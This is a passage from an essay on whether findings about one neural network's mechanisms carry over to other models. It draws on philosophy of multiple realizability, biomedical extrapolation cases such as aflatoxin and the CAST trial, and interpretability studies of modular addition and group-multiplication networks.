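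Kim's worry is about q, since tests on the studied system give information about p and may give none about q. But ignorance of q is not evidence that it is low. The conclusion that a behavioural forecast will probably fail also requires the premises that the target is likely to have a different mechanism and that the difference affects this behaviour. Kim's assumption that regularities in behaviour depend on physical mechanisms does not supply these premises, since two mechanisms can support the same regularity. The jade example also suggests a remedy, which is to sample nephrite as well. Similarly, a behavioural pattern that holds across models known to work differently is better evidence about the next model than the same pattern in many copies of one design.

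A projected mechanism is wrong with probability 1 − m, here 40 per cent, even if the target behaves exactly as predicted. The case against projecting mechanisms needs a reason to think that m is low, and the philosophical argument doesn't provide one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* explains that the mere possibility of pain without a given brain state refutes the claim that they are identical, because if they were, one couldn't occur without the other. An imaginary Martian who feels pain without that brain state is enough to refute the claim, but a forecast depends on how often mechanisms actually differ. Neural networks sometimes reach one behaviour by different algorithms, and so do some nerve circuits. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens when developers change a model's size, data or architecture.

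Block's reasoning makes q nearly equal to p only if training rewards the behaviour itself, does so in both the studied system and the target, and covers the situations in the forecast. Copying names probably meets all three conditions. Texts repeat names constantly, so a model that predicts the surname has a lower loss, whatever mechanism it uses. A model's response to an unusual typing error is closer to the pilots' toothache.

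Refusals of dangerous requests fall somewhere in between. Developers train models to refuse, which is a reason to expect the next model to refuse too, but training rewards refusal only on the prompts it includes. Two mechanisms that earn the same reward on those prompts may lead to different behaviour on others, which a safety assessment also has to cover. The appeal to selection is therefore weakest for unfamiliar prompts, where a forecaster also has the least behavioural evidence.

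### When differences in mechanism can be ignored

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, introduces the idea of conditional irrelevance, which offers a way to state when a difference in mechanism doesn't matter. A lower-level detail is irrelevant to an outcome, given an upper-level variable, if changing the detail makes no difference to the outcome as long as the upper-level variable keeps its value. In a container of gas, for example, the speeds of the molecules affect the pressure, but if the volume and temperature are fixed, it doesn't matter which molecules are fast and which are slow.

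Lower-level details can be irrelevant in this sense even when a higher-level generalization depends on them. Discussing work by the philosopher of physics Robert Batterman, Woodward notes that the generalizations of psychology would be false if the human brain had a sufficiently different structure. Economics is independent of neurobiology only to the extent that economists can model people's choices adequately without it.

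Batterman wants to explain why some details of a system do not affect its behaviour. Physicists speak of universality when systems made of very different materials behave in the same way, as many fluids do near the critical point, where the distinction between liquid and gas disappears. They explain it with the renormalization group, a mathematical technique that describes a system at coarser and coarser scales and shows which microscopic differences do not affect its large-scale behaviour. Batterman regards multiple realizability as an instance of universality, and thinks similar explanations may be available outside physics. For language models, such an explanation would have to go beyond observing that two circuits produce the same behaviour and show why the differences between them do not affect it.

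The criterion gives different results for different forecasts. Suppose that one model retrieves "Vantongeren" by matching the token "Ilse" and another by keeping a record of each character in the story. If the forecast is only that the model will complete a correctly spelt name, the method may not matter as long as it retrieves the surname. The method does matter if the forecast concerns misspelt names or a text in which two women are called Ilse. Researchers can test whether the method matters by intervening on models of each kind.

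Conditional irrelevance tests a given upper-level description but doesn't select it. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionism has no good way to select one. Woodward had earlier proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which roughly means just specific enough to bring it about. The standard example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet target, "the target was red" seems a better explanation than "the target was scarlet".

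Franklin-Hall replies that this depends on the alternative. Suppose the target is either scarlet or cyan. Switching between them starts or stops the pecking, just as switching between red and another colour does, so both explanations pass. One could add a rule that the explanation must cover every circumstance in which the pigeon would peck. But then the best explanation would be that someone showed the pigeon a red target, gave it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum, which explains almost nothing.

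Woodward's 2018 paper reformulates proportionality to avoid problems with the earlier versions. Whether or not the new version works in general, a forecaster's purpose helps to narrow the choice of description. A description can still be too broad, though. "The model copies names with an induction head, or from a record of the characters, or in some other way" is true of every model that copies names, and it can't be used to predict anything beyond the copying.

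### How finely to describe a mechanism

The number of mechanisms behind a behaviour also depends on how finely one describes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that defenders of multiple realizability had described mental states so coarsely that even very loose similarities put a human and an octopus in the same state, but had described brains so finely that small differences counted as different physical states. Bechtel and Mundale maintained that much of the apparent multiplicity disappears when one describes both at the same level of detail. They observed that neuroscientists rely on common mechanisms across species when they study how brains process visual information.

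Lawrence Shapiro made a related argument in 2000. He held that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two realizations of a corkscrew in any interesting sense, because their physical differences do not help to remove a cork. This leads to a dilemma. If two devices do not differ in the properties that let them perform their function, they share one realization. If they differ greatly in those properties, few generalizations will be true of both, and those few will be "numbingly dull", such as that mousetraps catch mice.

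The first half of the dilemma seems right. The second half is too hasty, because Shepard's curve is not dull and it holds for both pigeons and people. Shapiro could answer that pigeon and human brains may share the relevant mechanism at some level of description, but then whether they count as sharing a mechanism depends heavily on the level chosen.

Putnam cited the octopus eye as a case of nearly identical structures in unrelated animals. In 2004 Mark Couch compared it with the primate eye and noted that the two have different visual pigments, retinas and ways of focusing light. They also respond to different stimuli and have different reaction times, so Couch denied that they have quite the same function. The same problem arises when comparing a small model with a more capable one. If only the more capable model completes misspelt names, then the two models' behaviours differ when described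 in fine detail, and they are not a case of one behaviour realized by two mechanisms.

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro set a demanding standard, counting something as multiple realization only if it would be incompatible with theories that identify the mind with the brain. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, a series of posts about the book, they conclude that the evidence for widespread multiple realization is much weaker than Fodor assumed. This conclusion gives some support to projecting mechanisms from one model to another, but less than it appears to, because a difference between two circuits might be too slight to settle a debate about the mind and still change how a model responds to an unusual prompt.

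Whether a larger model "has the same mechanism" depends on how finely the mechanism is described. The finest description of the mechanism for copying surnames is a particular numbered head, which even the same model retrained with another seed may lack. A coarser description is an induction head somewhere in the network. A larger model could well have one, and this description still predicts trouble with misspelt first names. A still coarser description is whatever retrieves the surname from the prompt rather than from the model's parameters. More models fit this description, but it predicts little except that the copying will stop if someone deletes the surname.

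Each step makes the claim more likely to be true but less informative. A researcher who looks inside the larger model first can always find a description loose enough to fit both models, so they have to choose the level of detail, and the interventions that would show the claim to be false, before looking.

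## What biology and medicine show about extrapolating from mechanisms

Biologists have long had to extrapolate from one system to another. They can't test a suspected carcinogen on people, so they test it on rats and then have to decide how far the result applies to humans. The philosopher Daniel Steel examines such inferences in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). What he calls the problem of extrapolation is how to draw a conclusion about one population from a causal relation known to hold in another, when the two almost certainly differ in ways that affect the relation.

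### The extrapolator's circle

The simplest approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a relation found in the animal also holds in humans unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, points out that this oddly makes an extrapolation easier to justify when researchers know less about the two populations, because they then know of fewer differences between them.

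Simple induction has also failed. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, mention the drug benoxaprofen, which worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed a significant number of elderly patients when doctors began to prescribe it routinely. If a result can fail to carry over from younger people to older ones, a general resemblance between rats and humans is weak support for extrapolating from rats to humans.

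Showing that the target has the same mechanism would justify the extrapolation better, but it leads to the extrapolator's circle. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) gives a schematic case in which X causes Z, and Z causes Y, in the studied population. To confirm that the target has this mechanism, researchers would have to learn that X causes Z and Z causes Y there too. But then they would already know that X causes Y in the target, and would not need the original study. The earlier argument for projecting circuits between language models was circular in the same way.

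*Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal research, sets two requirements for justifying extrapolation from animals to humans. The justification has to work even when the animal and humans differ in causally relevant ways, since they nearly always do. It also has to rely on only limited information about humans to establish that the animal is a suitable model.

### Comparative process tracing

In Steel's solution, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, stage by stage. They then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ significantly. Knowledge of related species helps identify these stages. For example, species often metabolise a compound differently, and its metabolism often determines whether it causes cancer.

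Even some of these stages may not need a separate check. Khosrowi illustrates this with a chain that runs from exposure to a chemical, C, to cancer, Y:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

If the species are most likely to differ at Z and E, and C can affect Y only through E, researchers can compare the species at E alone. If exposure changes E in humans as it does in the animal, no earlier difference has blocked the effect. If E does not respond in humans, the species must differ somewhere upstream, although the comparison does not show where.

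This inference works only if E is a bottleneck and also affects Y in humans. Even then, it shows only that exposure makes some difference to cancer in humans, not how much. It also doesn't establish that humans share stages X to B, because different stages could have produced the same change in E. Comparative process tracing can therefore support a forecast of an effect without showing that the target has the whole mechanism.

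### Aflatoxin in mice, rats and humans

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that moulds produce in peanuts and other food. It caused liver cancer in rats, but a standard strain of laboratory mice developed no tumours even when their food contained 150,000 parts per billion. People who had eaten contaminated food had higher rates of liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of liver cancer. Exposing people to aflatoxin in a trial would have been unethical, so scientists needed to know whether humans respond to it like rats or like mice.

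Aflatoxin does its damage only after phase I metabolism in the liver converts it into a highly reactive compound called an epoxide. In phase II, an enzyme can neutralise the epoxide by joining it to a molecule called glutathione. Any remaining epoxide can bind to DNA, forming adducts that cause mutations. Steel reports that the same type of mutation appeared in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. It also appeared in activated cancer-causing genes in exposed rats, but not in unexposed ones.

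Comparing phase I alone would wrongly suggest that mice are more vulnerable to aflatoxin than rats or humans. *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) reports that mouse liver preparations make the epoxide about twice as fast as rat preparations and five times as fast as human ones. But mice also have an extremely effective phase II enzyme. In one study, mouse liver had 52 times as much of this enzyme's detoxifying activity as rat liver, and only 1.2 per cent as much aflatoxin bound to DNA.

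Interventions confirmed that the enzyme accounts for the difference. Mice without the gene for it had 112 times as many adducts as normal mice. Rats have a gene for a similar enzyme but normally make little of it. When researchers stimulated its production, the rats became resistant to aflatoxin too. Human liver has hardly any of this enzyme activity, so the rat was the better model for humans.

Rats and humans differ, however, in how they make and remove the epoxide. At the low concentrations that food produces in the human liver, an enzyme called CYP1A2 makes most of the epoxide, whereas the rat version seems to contribute little. Humans also have even less of the phase II activity than rats do, which should make them far more vulnerable. Yet studies of human liver tissue and cells suggest that the DNA damage is closer to that in rats than this difference would predict. Eaton and colleagues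 suggest that other ways of disposing of the epoxide, or more efficient DNA repair, make up for the missing activity. They still consider the rat a useful surrogate because the overall balance between making and removing the epoxide is similar.

So the extrapolation succeeded when the mechanism was described at one level, as the liver making an epoxide and failing to neutralise enough of it before it damages DNA. Extrapolating the rat's particular enzymes to humans would have been partly wrong. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Trott, citing Steel's book, reports that humans had substantially more adducts than rats, which would make the effect in rats a lower bound for humans. But a later review, *Aflatoxin B1*, reports the highest adduct levels in rat cells.

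### Whether the rats were still necessary

Howick and colleagues deny that this example escapes the circle. Scientists needed a study that included humans to show that phase I is similar, and another that used human samples to compare phase II. Howick and colleagues argue that this human evidence made the rat studies redundant. They make the same objection to bottlenecks, since anyone who knows where the bottleneck is in humans no longer needs to study the earlier stages in rats.

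This goes too far. Howick and colleagues themselves note that the phase II evidence came from laboratory tests on blood samples, not clinical outcomes. Tests on human cells in a dish can detect adducts and mutations, but they can't show whether a person would develop a tumour years later, and the rats provided evidence for that last step.

Khosrowi (2021) describes the difficulty better in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* by treating it as a matter of degree. Khosrowi calls it the extrapolator's bind and asks how much the original study still contributes once researchers have evidence from the target. The study might change their conclusion or make them more confident in it. If rats had never developed tumours, adducts in human cells would have been much weaker evidence of a cancer risk, so the rat studies contributed a good deal.

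Toxicologists combine such evidence using a scheme called the parallelogram, which Sutter (1995) traces to work by Sobels in the late 1970s. Its four corners are living rats, rat cells, living humans and human cells. Suppose a dose of some chemical produces 40 adducts per unit of DNA in living rats, 20 in rat cells and 30 in human cells. If the ratio between a living body and its cells is the same in both species, the estimate for living humans is 60, twice the figure for human cells. The rat cells are needed because, as Trott notes, comparing human cells directly with living rats could confuse a difference between species with a difference between a dish and a body.

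### Where mechanistic predictions went wrong

Howick and colleagues also object that researchers often don't know all the relevant mechanisms. Their main example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so doctors had good reason to expect the drugs to save lives.

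According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators randomly assigned 1,727 patients to a drug or a placebo (Howick and colleagues give the number as 1,827). Over an average of ten months, 33 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (4.5 per cent) died of arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of the 725 on placebo (1.2 per cent). Deaths from all causes numbered 56 on the two drugs (7.7 per cent) and 22 on placebo (3.0 per cent). The investigators stopped giving both drugs. In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarises, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died.

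The trial included only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed. The expected mechanism was therefore working up to that stage in every participant, yet more of those given the drugs died. The drugs also acted by a harmful route that bypassed the suppression of extra beats, which had looked like a bottleneck on the way to preventing sudden death. Howick and colleagues ask how anyone using Steel's method could be sure that no such route exists. The same question applies when a component of a language model responds to a patch as predicted, because another path could still affect the output.

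CAST tested whether an intermediate effect led to the expected final outcome in one group of patients, so it is not an example of a failed extrapolation between populations. It also does not support extrapolating from outcomes alone. The *Preliminary report* left open whether its results applied to other patients, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that doctors later applied them to several other heart conditions without direct evidence.

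Another objection is that scientists discover most mechanisms under tightly controlled laboratory conditions. For instance, the herbal remedy St John's wort stimulates liver enzymes that break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. But a clinical study suggested that it did not lower the levels of certain steroids, presumably because something in the body compensated.

Aflatoxin research provides a clearer case. One study of human enzymes used aflatoxin concentrations of 25 micromolar and above, and concluded that the enzyme CYP3A4 makes most of the aflatoxin epoxide. Eaton and colleagues reply that this enzyme is largely inactive at the much lower concentrations that result from eating contaminated food. Another study, using 0.1 micromolar, attributed more than 95 per cent of the epoxide to CYP1A2. Both enzymes are part of the human mechanism, but the first study's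 high concentrations made the wrong one look dominant. A researcher who studies a model's circuit only on artificial prompts could make a similar mistake.

Howick and colleagues also point out that mechanisms can behave paradoxically. Drugs for epilepsy sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes make depression worse. Two populations could therefore share a mechanism that acts differently in each. Howick and colleagues think that attributing every such case to some undiscovered difference assumes a determinism that needs its own defence. That assumption is easier to defend for a neural network, which gives the same probabilities for the same input apart from small numerical variations, but researchers would still have to find the difference.

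They concede that knowledge of mechanisms sometimes helps. Aspirin benefits patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a brain scan can distinguish the two. The liver breaks down the drug benoxaprofen, and frail elderly people have reduced liver function, so doctors should have suspected that trials on younger patients would mislead them.

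In both examples, doctors can use the mechanism to identify where a result does not apply. This is easier than showing where it does, because one known difference at an essential stage is enough to cast doubt on an extrapolation, while predicting that a result will hold also requires evidence that no other causal route will change the outcome.

### Similar rhythms from different circuits

Eve Marder's group has studied how much a mechanism can vary between animals of the same species, using the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters. One circuit in the ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire in a repeating order.

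Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the strength of the connections and the electrical properties of the cells. Widely different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms, so one could not tell from a recording of the rhythm alone which combination had produced it.

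All these versions had the same basic design, and a philosopher might reasonably count them as one mechanism. Later experiments on real crabs suggest that differences between versions can still matter. In 2010 Marder's group reported that warming the ganglion from 7 to 23°C made the rhythm about four times as fast but hardly changed the relative timing of the neurons. In 2012 Tang, Taylor, Rinberg and Marder reported that above 23°C the timing varied more from one animal to another, and that at extreme temperatures the circuits lost their rhythm but regained it when they cooled.

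The crabs in the 2012 study had spent at least three weeks in water at 7, 11 or 19°C. When their circuits were tested between 11 and 23°C, the rhythm did not depend on the temperature a crab had lived at. At higher test temperatures, the rhythm was less regular in circuits from cold-water crabs than in those from warm-water crabs. This is direct evidence that circuits can behave alike across many conditions and still respond differently to new ones.

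Block's argument about selection may explain the pattern. Crabs live in water of varying temperature, so natural selection should favour circuits that keep their timing across the usual range, whatever their internal settings. Selection has much less influence on how the circuits behave at temperatures that crabs rarely meet. Unfamiliar prompts may be the equivalent of those rare temperatures for language models, though heating a circuit until it fails is very different from training a model to be more capable.

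Evidence about a mechanism also depends on the conditions of the experiment. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (2020), Alonso and Marder simulated several circuits that kept their rhythm as the temperature changed. Deleting an electrical current from one of these circuits could have different effects at high and low temperatures, so an ablation experiment at a single temperature would have given an incomplete account of what that current contributed.

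### Explaining an effect and predicting one

Before scientists compared human and rat cells, they already knew that people had eaten aflatoxin and that some had developed liver cancer. They wanted to know whether aflatoxin had caused the cancer, instead of or in addition to hepatitis B. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation because it attributes an effect already observed in the target to a cause. Predictive extrapolation predicts the effect of an intervention that nobody has yet tried in the target.

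Prediction is harder because the target may provide no relevant data. In Khosrowi's example, a programme that gives people free insecticide-treated bed nets reduces malaria in one region because people hang the nets over their beds. In another region, where nobody has ever had such nets, people might use them for fishing. Researchers can't learn from a survey of current behaviour there what proportion of recipients would hang the nets up, or how much malaria this would prevent. They could find out by handing out nets, but then they would no longer need to extrapolate.

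Researchers could still test parts of the mechanism by exposing local mosquitoes to the insecticide or asking people what they would do with a net. People may misjudge or misreport their future behaviour, and Khosrowi does not expect their answers to reveal the size of the effect. But the answers could give some support to the assumption that the mechanism is similar.

A nutrition programme shows how easily researchers can overlook the stage that matters. Howick and colleagues describe a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that provided food, health care and education for mothers and young children, and severe malnutrition fell by at least a third. A similar project in Bangladesh had little effect, and the explanations came only after it had failed. The children's biology was probably much the same, but families often gave the extra food to other members of the household. The project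 also taught mothers about nutrition, but men did the shopping and, in many homes, a mother-in-law was in charge.

A new intervention can also change the mechanism on which a forecast relies. Steel discusses an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone benefited. But landowners had to clear their fields quickly for the second crop, so they began to rent combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers. Poorer villagers lost wages, and there was a decline in the feasts and other customs that landowners had used to secure their labour. Even a perfect account of the old village economy could have given a wrong forecast, because the project altered that economy. Further training similarly intervenes on a language model by changing the parameters that make up its circuits.

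Explaining why an existing model behaves as it does is therefore closer to the aflatoxin case, while predicting how a model that nobody has trained yet will behave is closer to the bed net case. Prediction is even harder here than in Khosrowi's bed net example, because researchers can at least study the mosquitoes and people in the region without nets, whereas an untrained model has no learned components to test.

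### Extrapolating without process tracing

Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, considers Steel's account the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without process tracing. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares process tracing with three other methods biologists use: generalising from past cases, reasoning from evolutionary relationships, and relying on results that are robust across different models. It concludes that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the animal and humans have similar mechanisms.

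CAST may be a case where extrapolation could have succeeded without process tracing. The investigators tested a third drug, moricizine, which also suppressed extra heartbeats. After the results for encainide and flecainide, someone could have correctly predicted that moricizine would be harmful too, without knowing how the first two drugs killed patients. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that a second trial ended early, partly because patients had an excessive rate of cardiac death during their first two weeks on moricizine.

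Aflatoxin is a less favourable case for this approach. Rats and trout developed tumours and mice did not, so a count of species would have favoured the right answer for humans. But that answer would have depended on which species scientists had happened to test, and the count would have given no reason to group humans with rats rather than mice, whereas the comparison of phase II enzymes did.

Reasoning from evolutionary relationships applies only partly to AI. When developers train an existing model further, the resulting model inherits the original's parameters, much as related species inherit genes from a common ancestor. A larger model trained from random parameters has no such ancestor, so the closest biological comparison is with traits that evolved more than once, such as the eyes of octopuses and mammals.

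## Small-network experiments: the same task solved in different ways

Researchers can train a small neural network hundreds of times from different random parameters and see how often the same mechanism forms, which biologists can't do with the evolution of eyes. Many of these training experiments use modular addition, in which a sum starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock have a modulus of 12, so a nine-hour shift that starts at 5 o'clock ends at 2. Researchers can test a network on every sum, because there are few of them and each has a known answer.

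### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They worked out from the network's parameters and activations that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

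On a clock face, each hour takes up 30°. The 9 stands at 270° and the 5 at 150°, which makes 420°, or a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of the 2. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with a trigonometric identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It does the same for the sine. Each possible answer then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer, 2, scores cos 0° = 1. Its neighbour 3 scores cos 30° = 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

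A small error could give 3 the highest score, but adding a second circle widens the margin. If each hour takes up 150° on the second circle, 3 scores −0.87 there. The combined score is 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. The network Nanda and colleagues examined used five circles, each with its own step size, or frequency. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except these five reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

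### A change of mechanism during training

The same network first learned to solve the task in another way. It soon got every training pair right but failed on most of the test pairs. Its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by measuring two losses. The first, with only the five key frequencies kept, shows how well the rotation mechanism works alone. The second, on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, shows how well the network can do without the mechanism. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the key frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, removing them raised the training-pair loss more and more, although the network's ordinary training and test losses hardly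 moved. The memorised answers disappeared between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the test loss suddenly fell.

The likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, because rotation solves the task with smaller parameters than memorising does. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar constraint. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Varma and colleagues also explained grokking as a competition between two circuits. They used this account to correctly predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general rule goes back to memorising after further training on much less data.

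For thousands of epochs, the network gave the same answers to its training pairs while the mechanism behind them changed. Someone extrapolating from its test scores at epoch 9,000 would have expected it to keep failing on new pairs, even though a mechanism that could solve them was already in place. This supports examining a network's internals, but Nanda and colleagues could compute their measurements only because they knew which frequencies the finished network used. They add that they could not predict when the jump would come.

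### Clock and Pizza

Two fully trained networks can also solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention gave every token the same fixed weight. Both learned to answer every sum correctly. The network with ordinary attention used rotation, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. This requires multiplying the two inputs' sines and cosines, which ordinary attention makes possible. The network with fixed attention used a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

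Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, and then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre to the 7. The midpoint between 11 and 3, which also add up to 2, lies halfway from the centre to the 1. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on the line through 1 and 7, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, as if it had cut the face into slices. This requires absolute values, which an MLP layer can easily compute.

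The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The pairs 10 and 4 and 9 and 3 have different sums, but both have their midpoint at the centre of the clock, where all the lines meet. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones cause a similar problem. Using several circles mostly solves it, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer to 32.8 per cent of sums and three circles to 91.4 per cent.

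Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. The first is how similarly the output responds to small changes in each input's vector. A Pizza network uses the midpoint of the two vectors, which depends equally on both, so the responses should match, whereas in a Clock network they generally differ. The similarity was 99.37 per cent in the network with fixed attention and 33.36 per cent in the ordinary one. The second measure, "distance irrelevance", is low if the score for the correct answer depends heavily on the distance between the inputs. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network, whose midpoints approach the centre as the inputs move apart, and 0.85 for the Clock network.

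The second measure uses only the networks' outputs. Even when two networks are always right, researchers can tell them apart by how strongly each favours the right answer. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for such behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms. Multiple realizability is therefore a bigger problem when extrapolating from a single accuracy score than from detailed behavioural evidence.

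Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention varying between fixed and ordinary. Stronger attention produced Clock and weaker attention produced Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them, though some networks near the boundary may have used both. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn Clock, so at some intermediate settings, widening the network was enough to change the algorithm. A larger network therefore does not always solve a task in the same way as a smaller one with the same design and training data.

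These experiments show that such a change is possible and identify some of the conditions for it, but they can't show how often it happens in large language models. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task, only 34.31 per cent arranged the numbers in circles, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. All these percentages depend on the settings they chose to sample, most of which weaken attention in a way that ordinary language models do not. A language model also has to learn a huge number of tasks with one set of parameters. This might allow several mechanisms per task or rule out most of the alternatives, and modular addition gives little evidence either way.

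### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which gives conditions under which a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, to add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, first divide each by 3. The remainders are 0 and 2, so the answer must leave a remainder of 2. When divided by 4, each leaves 1, so the answer must again leave 2. The only hour that meets both conditions is 2.

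This exact method is impossible with a prime modulus such as 59 or 113. McCracken and colleagues found that the networks use an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the correct answer belongs to that set. Neurons for other circles respond to other sets, and together the neurons single out one number. They tested this in transformers and MLP-only networks, with one to four layers each, and could replace the first-layer neurons with simple waves without reducing accuracy.

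Whether Clock and Pizza count as one mechanism thus depends on how finely one describes them. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that run the same search, one using a linked list and the other a queue. Their coarser description predicts that the number of circles grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and this held closely for Clock, Pizza and MLP networks. Someone could use it to estimate how many circles a network would need for a much larger modulus without knowing which version it would learn. But they would need the finer description to predict which sums would fail if all but one circle were removed.

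McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to follow the exact theorem, and loosened their description when networks learned frequencies that did not divide the modulus. The looser description still gave a testable prediction, but one-layer MLP networks without a trainable embedding (the step that turns each input number into a vector) are an exception. They use all the possible frequencies, whose number is about half the modulus. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding sharply reduces the number of frequencies used, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

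### Three accounts of the same kind of network

Researchers have also disagreed about what mechanism a network has. In one case, the network's task was to combine permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. There are 120 of these, and doing one after another always has the same result as a single rearrangement, which the network had to predict. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and modular addition is a simpler example.

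Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Removing the main part of this product from the network's activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. In 50 runs with different seeds, the networks learned different sets of matrices, and not always the same number. Chughtai and colleagues inferred that the general algorithm is universal but the particular circuits are not.

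Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. In the 128 networks they trained on this task, nearly all the neurons sorted permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that put a certain object in first place. Knowing enough of the cosets that contain the answer identifies it without multiplying matrices. Apart from one trivial case, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication.

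Most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts, because cosets and matrices are mathematically related and an ablation that damages one damages the other. To separate the accounts, Stander and colleagues needed an intervention whose effect only one account predicted. In their coset account, a neuron adds two numbers, and the important thing is whether they cancel out. But the neuron outputs zero for any negative total, so a negative total looks the same as a pair that cancelled. Stander and colleagues changed the neurons to output the absolute value of the total instead. The loss fell, which the coset account predicts but the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

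Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found a structure that both teams had missed and that partly reconciles their accounts. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors. They also devised a stricter test, in which a program uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. Using their own explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. The remaining networks might work somewhat differently, or the proof might give too low a minimum for them.

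These networks had a single hidden layer, and the researchers could test every possible input. Even so, a researcher who inferred from them that a larger network also uses matrix multiplication would probably have started from a wrong account of the small one. A successful ablation supports such an inference only to the extent that rival accounts predicted a different result.

### Several explanations for one network

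Further experiments could at least favour one account in the dispute over permutations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the usual tests always single out one explanation. They apply the statistical idea of identifiability to explanations of neural networks. A statistical model is identifiable if the data, under given assumptions, allow only one set of values for its parameters.

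One of their examples is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Among the several ways to compute XOR, one is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, then whether the second is true without the first, and return true if either holds. Both methods always give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

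The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to list all its possible circuits. Many of them reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They also searched the network for candidate algorithms using interchange interventions, the test that Geiger and colleagues used to compare a network with an algorithm. More than one algorithm passed with a perfect score, and the same algorithm passed in more than one place in the network.

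Having several explanations of a network isn't always a problem. Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single true way to divide a network into parts, since different divisions suit different purposes. But Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations that conflict even when the purpose and the method of simplification are the same. They suggest that researchers could still accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the network. This is reasonable for the network being studied but riskier for extrapolating to another, because two explanations that give the same predictions for every test on one network may give different predictions for the other.

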